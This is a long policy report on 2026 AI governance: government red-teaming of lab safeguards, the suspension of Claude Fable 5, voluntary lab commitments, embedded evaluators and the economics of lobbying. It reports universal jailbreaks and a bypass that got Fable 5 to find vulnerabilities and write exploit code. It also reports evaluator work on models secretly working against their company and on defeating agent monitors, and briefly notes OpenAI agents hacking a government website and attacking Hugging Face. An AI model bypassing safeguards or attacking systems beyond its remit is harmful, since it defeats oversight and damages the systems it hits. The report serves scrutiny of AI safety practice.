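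UK AISI probably affected the launches, because it attacked prototypes of the safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. OpenAI does not say which fixes it finished before releasing ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the whole system substantially stronger by the end of testing. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

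Anthropic made the most fundamental repair. After government testers built a universal jailbreak that its filters could not detect, the company redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not just that one technique. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defenses in September. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says which faults it repaired before a launch and which it repaired later.

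Almost everything known about these repairs comes from the companies that made them. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI's research led to concrete security improvements, but it referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, as did the UK AI Security Institute. The confirmation makes the companies' accounts more credible, since officials are unlikely to endorse an invented story. But the institutes also benefit from looking useful, and outsiders cannot check how serious each fault was or whether the repair worked.

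OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators should disclose, including the system, the methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. OpenAI's own account of the CAISI test discloses less than that. It gives a success rate of about 50% but not the number of attempts the testers made. Security is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but the number of attempts would not help an attacker.

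The governments' contribution is also difficult to separate from everyone else's. OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and nobody knows how strong they would have been without UK AISI. A lab could estimate the government's contribution by having its own team and a government team test the same system separately. If the lab finds 20 faults and the government 12, with 6 on both lists, the government has added 6 that the lab missed. The lab also caught half of the government's 12, so it has probably caught about half of all the faults, which implies a total of about 40. Together the teams found 26, leaving about 14 undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find, which is unlikely, but even a rough figure would be more informative than a list of successes.

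### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Testing before launch did not prevent a much larger intervention in 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic does not say how many of those hours came from the governments, or whether their work led to any changes before the launch.

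On June 12, Anthropic received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

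The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument, because a jailbreak adds danger only if it gives an attacker something hard to get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the comparison covered only what Amazon had reported. A more persistent attacker might have got further with the same technique.

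The government's account is much shorter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate. Officials may have had other evidence or may not have waited for CAISI's opinion.

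The administration was also already in conflict with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* recounts that the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. The dispute may have had no influence on the June order, but without published reasons, outsiders could not be sure.

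### Can using a model count as an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Kessler said that the letter, unlike a license application, did not need review by other departments.

The legal basis is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Export law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the government can restrict it. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and that another company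 would need to run it.

Commerce could answer that foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a competing model on the replies, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay doubts that this is enough, because the export rules do not treat releasing a finished program as exporting its source code, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. Lawfare finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order, partly on the ground that a model's output is information the government may not restrict in this way.

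On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Commerce a letter with twelve questions, including what technical tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). These questions would matter even if the order was lawful, because a company can hardly design a safer product to meet a standard it hasn't been told about.

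Export controls are also an awkward tool for this risk. If the danger was that criminals could use Fable 5 to break into computers, American criminals were as dangerous as foreign ones, yet the order did not apply to Americans. It stopped American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones.

### What Anthropic changed

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", in the words of a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

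The government's order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, so the filter may have made the public only slightly safer. Meanwhile, the partners using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access to it for at least two weeks. Whether the order reduced the total risk depends on how dangerous the bypass was, which only the government's unpublished evidence could settle.

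The Commerce Department got commitments from Anthropic in addition to the repair. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, adds that he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic listed four commitments, including earlier access to new models for government testers, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for government research. These may improve the safety of later releases more than the filter improved that of Fable 5, since testers would see both the model and its safeguards before a launch.

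### The request to delay GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back its next model at the US government's request, without any public order. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the delay the next day and said that a staggered release was not its preferred way to introduce models. A person familiar with its thinking told WIRED, in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that the company was unhappy but expected the arrangement to be temporary.

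The public release followed on July 9. DW, citing Axios, reported that the White House had cleared it after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. But a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that the government had given no approval because OpenAI did not need any. The official may have been right about the law, but OpenAI had acted as if it needed approval.

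Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, whose technical abilities he called impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If those changes strengthened the safeguards, this could be the best example so far of government testing making a model safer before its release. But Altman did not specify the changes in that remark. He also had an incentive to praise the officials, because they could make his next launch difficult.

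### Power without a licensing law

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory license for releasing AI models. The two orders don't conflict legally, because the disclaimer applies only to the executive order's section on frontier models and leaves the government's other powers in place. A developer might have thought the disclaimer gave broader protection than it did.

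Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. After hearing that, a lab's lawyers would probably treat the path as nearly compulsory. In July, CNBC's sources said labs also needed the government to approve their lists of early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House again replied that participation was voluntary.

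These informal powers work quickly, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes a different objection from David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who warned that restricting advanced models departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race. Anthropic, which had asked for a government power to block unsafe models, complained that the June order did not follow a fair and transparent statutory process.

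Unexplained restrictions could also weaken the testing system, because a lab that expects officials to turn a minor finding into a worldwide shutdown has a reason to show them less. Anthropic responded by offering more access, but it was trying to get two suspended models back, and a company under less pressure might not do the same.

### The testing agreements in December 2026

The US arrangements still rely on the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and on older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The older partnerships continue under updated terms, a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware counts these five as every major American lab, although Meta is not among them. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

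Outsiders know little about the results. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that CAISI would probably keep evaluating models but might no longer be able to share its findings with the public. Some officials also thought the executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

The White House completed the order's voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and only companies that may take part know the details (Forlini, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still secret on September 10. According to people briefed on it, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can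 download. This omission is strange from a safety point of view, because testing before release matters more for open models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for strengthening the executive order, argues that the country should not have to rely on faith in institutions where it could have verifiable evidence. For testing, that could mean publishing how much time the evaluators had, what kinds of faults they found and which ones the company fixed before launch, without revealing how any attack worked.

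Testing remains voluntary in both countries, so a lab could decline to hand over its next model without breaking any testing law. In the United States, however, the lab would have to consider whether the Commerce Department might send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

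## Do labs keep the promises they make to governments?

Labs have at least partly kept many of their promises to governments, but they worded few of them precisely enough for anyone to tell when a company had broken one. Testing agreements let officials see some of what a lab does. For most other commitments since 2023, outsiders have had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, and it is often unclear whether a commitment changed what a company did.

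### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and help people recognize AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

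*Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) limited its promises about particular models to those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. Under a literal reading, a company slightly behind the leaders could release its best model untested without breaking its word. The September version closed much of this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own current best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

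Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this from outside the companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the White House text. For example, the three indicators for protecting model weights are whether the company secures the weights against theft, looks for threats from insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, giving a point only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to commit "generally" to protecting children.

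The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The table shows the six highest scorers and the commitments most relevant to a release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 30 indicators** | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
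| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for reporting faults | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, both low. They differ only because the paper lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the detailed table. The poor result on rewards for outsiders who report faults is more surprising, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise that it pays for them.

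### What a compliance score can measure

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so they could have kept the other seven without publishing anything. If everything they published was true, a company that scored 53% could have kept every promise and documented about half of them, or kept about half and documented all of those. Some silence about how companies protect model weights may be sensible, since a detailed description of the defenses would help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

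Public reporting is the fairest test because a company that promises to publish a report and doesn't has broken its promise. Only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, lost points for not adequately reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

Scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they had no audio or image models to which the promise applied. Anthropic (2025) explains in its public Transparency Hub that Claude produces text and that watermarks are mostly for images. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's full credit for information sharing rested partly on its agreement with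 the US testing center. The agreement was real, but it could not show how quickly OpenAI would report an accident, and in 2026 the company was late in telling Australia that its agents had hacked a government website.

The companies' own accounts are more favorable. Meta says it fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the program covers AI systems. In a report filed under a separate code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries, part of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that tests by the US and British institutes, METR, and the evaluator Apollo Research inform its reviews of new models.

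Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each commitment with the actions it had taken. On its later hub, Anthropic also links its practices to particular pledges, but it describes them as ways of "meeting and working towards" its commitments, so it is unclear which ones it has met. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as keeping a promise. Anthropic scored zero on using AI for society's greatest challenges. Eight months after the study's cutoff, it noted on its hub that the drug company Pfizer uses Claude to look for cancer treatments. Whether a sale to Pfizer fulfills a promise to support research depends on how broadly one reads the promise.

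These scores don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly persuaded careful companies to promise what they were already doing. That may have made it harder for them to stop, but the benefit is much smaller than the scores suggest.

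### Early access and published safety frameworks

Around the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, leading labs also promised governments early access to their models. The summit's main declaration was an agreement among governments and did not bind the companies. Early access could mean a week with the finished product or four months with a prototype, so a lab could keep its promise without giving officials enough time to find a serious fault.

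Follow-through varied by company. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of the 16 White House signatories credited with sharing non-public information with the US government. Their promises of access eventually changed their products, because joint testing in 2025 led both companies to make repairs. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not reach their testing agreements with the American center until May 2026, two and a half years after Bletchley.

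The commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check. The main commitment was for each company to produce a safety framework, and outsiders can see whether one exists. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati firms as well as the big American labs. In February 2025, METR listed such frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight had signed at Seoul, so at least half of the signatories had a framework within nine months.

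Counting frameworks does not show whether they would stop a dangerous release. Anthropic, for example, still had a framework after it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. To learn whether a company follows its framework, someone has to examine what the company does internally. METR began doing this with four of the Seoul signatories that same month. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

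### Evaluators inside the labs

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. They made these pledges to the public, but OpenAI has since presented its program as part of its commitments to the White House. "Employee-like access" is a more useful promise than "early access" because people know roughly what an employee can do, such as read internal messages and ask colleagues questions.

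Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, even though the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against giving the role to anyone with other significant business with the lab.

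The arrangement with METR is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so Anthropic seems to have compromised in the negotiations.

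Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom for now. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. METR published reviews of two other parts of the same report in October and November. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so these reviews do not show what the new access has added.

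OpenAI took longer, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI had fired three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with assessors.

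The terms differ by assessor. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They may talk to employees on an approved list. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will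 report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics quickly compared this with what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired employees, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to take back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article criticizes appear in announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

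OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. A lack of standards is a reason to start carefully, but Anthropic faced the same lack and gave METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI had argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots, and Von Arx gives the same reason for letting assessors interview staff freely. By December 2026, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise as he worded it.

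Narrow access can still be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. But so narrow a test can't establish whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules in general, and thezvi considers checking that to be an evaluator's main job.

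### The White House accord of September 2026

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported, though Microsoft had signed the commitments of 2023. Each signatory promised four layers of control:

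- internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, and to keep them from hacking into systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as saying that they are committed to these steps whether or not anyone requires them, and that it "may make sense" to make them law as the technology evolves. No law currently enforces the accord.

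The companies were clearer about who should check them than about what would count as passing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories agreed on neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which reports to the company's board, and negotiate what the auditor sees. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as companies that mainly train frontier models. Wang and colleagues had criticized the 2023 commitments for the same one-size-fits-all approach.

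The accord became easier to check on December 3, when administration officials met all six companies and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for their controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about their board committees, which they "will aim" to have meet by the same date to review compliance. It is too early to say whether any signatory has complied.

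Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors who could fill part of the auditor's role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible. The accord requires much less than Altman's pledge, so the agreements can satisfy the accord and still fall well short of the pledge.

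### Promises and legal duties

Voluntary promises have a clear advantage over laws in speed. The six companies signed the accord less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while Congress was still considering a bill with similar requirements. A company can also try out an arrangement such as Anthropic's with METR before anyone knows enough to write it into law.

These promises are weak when keeping them becomes difficult, because the company that made them decides whether to do so, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause and OpenAI did with employee-like access. Under a law, someone else decides, such as the European Commission for the AI Act. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". A court can order a company to produce documents and witnesses, whereas Apollo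 needs OpenAI's agreement to get either.

A law could also protect companies that cooperate on safety from antitrust suits. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

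But turning a promise into a law does not make it effective. A vague duty to protect children would be as hard to test as the vague promise was, and Wang and colleagues found little evidence so far on whether mandatory AI policies work better than voluntary ones. Enforcement would also depend on a science of testing that does not yet exist. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. An auditor required by law may therefore still miss an important fault.

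The case for legal duties is strongest where the obstacle is a company's unwillingness, as it is with giving auditors access, letting them publish and reporting accidents. Labs could do some of these things without waiting for a law. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, what they did to fulfill each part and whether they would have done it anyway. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. The milestones the White House announced in December include a review by each company's board committee, but no public report.

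## When does a company's advice inform lawmakers, and when does it mislead them?

A lawmaker turning a lab's promise into a legal duty has to decide how strict to make that duty, but the people who know most about the risk usually work for the lab. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades. Their models suggest that a biased adviser can still be useful, but also that lobbying can distort policy even when nobody says anything false.

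### A model of biased advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not, and the two want somewhat different decisions. Economists call the adviser's claims cheap talk, because nobody can check them and lying carries no penalty.

Suppose a lab knows how risky its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules, on the same scale, to equal the risk. The lab wants rules 0.1 less strict, perhaps because it has to pay for compliance, and the regulator knows this. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

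A lab cannot credibly tell a regulator its risk just by reporting a number. If the regulator believed every report, a lab with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 to get the policy it prefers. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the lab would start subtracting 0.2, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the lab says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.7, and the regulator sets policy at the average risk each word implies, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A lab whose risk is exactly 0.7 wants a policy of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. With a lower risk it prefers 0.35, and with a higher risk it prefers 0.85, so it has no reason to lie. A line at 0.5 would fail because the policies would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a lab with a risk of 0.55 would want 0.45 and therefore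 falsely say "low".

Without advice, the regulator would choose 0.5 every time, and its average squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. Even this crude advice cuts the error to 0.031. The dividing line is at 0.5 plus twice the lab's bias, so it reaches 1 when the bias is 0.25. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the lab would say "low" whatever the risk, and the regulator would learn nothing.

A lab with a smaller bias can send more than two messages. According to *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), it can credibly send N different messages only if its bias is below 1/(2N(N − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three.

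| How much less strict the lab wants the rules | Credible messages | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure | 0 |
| 0.05 | Three | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Two | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None that informs | 0.083 |

These are the best outcomes the model allows. If the regulator ignores the lab, the lab has no reason to be truthful, and the regulator can then go on ignoring it. But Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful AI Advisors* that people in experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. When the researchers gave language models the adviser's role, the models mostly stated the truth plus their bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. Professional lobbyists have more reason to be vague. Officials may also not know how biased a real lab is, or in which direction, since it might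 want looser rules for itself and stricter ones for a rival.

The lab also suffers from its own lack of credibility. Before it knows the result of a test, its average loss equals the regulator's error plus 0.01, the square of its bias, so it can expect to gain as much as the regulator from better information. This no longer holds once the lab knows the result. If the risk turns out to be 0.5, the lab wants the regulator to choose 0.4, so saying "low" and getting 0.35 is better for it than proving the truth and getting 0.5. Regulators would therefore do well to agree on access before a test, when a lab has less to hide.

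### Evidence that officials can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a company can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Suppose five labs have risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each can publish a genuine test result or keep it secret. If all five stayed silent, the regulator would assume each had the average risk of 0.5, so the two safest labs gain by publishing. The average among the silent labs is then 0.7, so the lab at 0.5 gains by publishing too. That raises the average to 0.8, and the lab at 0.7 also publishes. Only the riskiest lab is still silent, so the regulator can infer that its risk is 0.9.

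A regulator can count on labs to disclose bad results only if it is suspicious of silence and knows that the results exist. A lab can also run twenty tests and publish the best three, or have a good security reason to publish none. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a sophisticated decision-maker who understands the subject and the advisers' preferences may learn everything relevant even if the advisers don't compete. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, though it can help when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

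Independent experts make the regulator less dependent on the lab. Suppose a government expert can establish only whether the risk is above or below 0.5. The regulator then chooses 0.75 or 0.25, and its average error is 0.021. That is lower than the 0.031 it achieved with only the lab's advice, even though the lab knows far more than the expert. If the lab then adds its own advice, the error falls to 0.015. A testing body such as CAISI can therefore be worth funding even if it knows less than the labs.

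Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari note that consulting several advisers can help whether or not anyone can verify what they say. But two labs that want a looser rule may leave out the same facts, so officials will usually learn more from a lab and one of its critics than from two labs.

### Capture and help for allies

These models assume that officials want the right policy and lack only information. The economist George Stigler was less trusting, arguing in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now closely associate the article with that idea.

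Capture happens partly because small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups with little at stake. If a rule costs 100 million people $2 each and earns five companies $40 million each, the companies will hire lobbyists, but few of the people will write a letter. For this reason, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

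*Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes a crude case of capture, in which the US agency overseeing offshore drilling accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from oil companies before the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture does not require corruption. An official who talks to the same few labs every week may honestly come to share their idea of what is reasonable. ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article, and he surely did, since industries have had to accept many rules they fought. His theory gives officials a reason to check who benefits from a rule, but it cannot settle whether a particular rule resulted from capture.

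Lobbyists also spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to change minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained this in 2006 by treating lobbying as a subsidy. Legislators lack the staff time to pursue all their goals, and lobbyists offer free research and drafting for the goals they share. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week to divide between an AI bill and a housing bill. If a lab contributes 20 hours of work on the AI bill, that bill advances faster even though nobody has changed their opinion.

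*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) gives another reason such help can benefit both sides. In its model, a regulator who cannot tell good proposals from self-serving ones must sometimes reject both. Teaching the regulator to recognize good proposals therefore makes those proposals more likely to pass.

A lab can improve safety by helping a legislator who wants good safety rules and lacks the staff to write them. But the lab chooses whom to help, and a legislator whose bill no company likes gets no such help. The bills that reach a vote may therefore be a biased selection, even if every sentence in them is accurate. This makes it hard to judge lobbying by fact-checking what lobbyists say.

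### Rules that cost rivals more

A company may welcome a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts competitors more. For example, a safety law that costs every developer $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 4% from one with $500 million.

Such a rule may still be worth having. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate version of Stigler's theory, in which regulation can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. Established drug companies can much more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make American banks safer, but they also led many smaller banks to leave the market.

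Size thresholds remove much of this problem. If the law exempts developers with less than $1 billion in revenue, the smaller company in the example pays nothing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly recommends that a law on frontier AI apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. A threshold creates a smaller problem for companies close to it, because a developer whose revenue grows from $990 million to $1.01 billion would owe the entire $20 million increase in compliance costs. Lawmakers could avoid this jump by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

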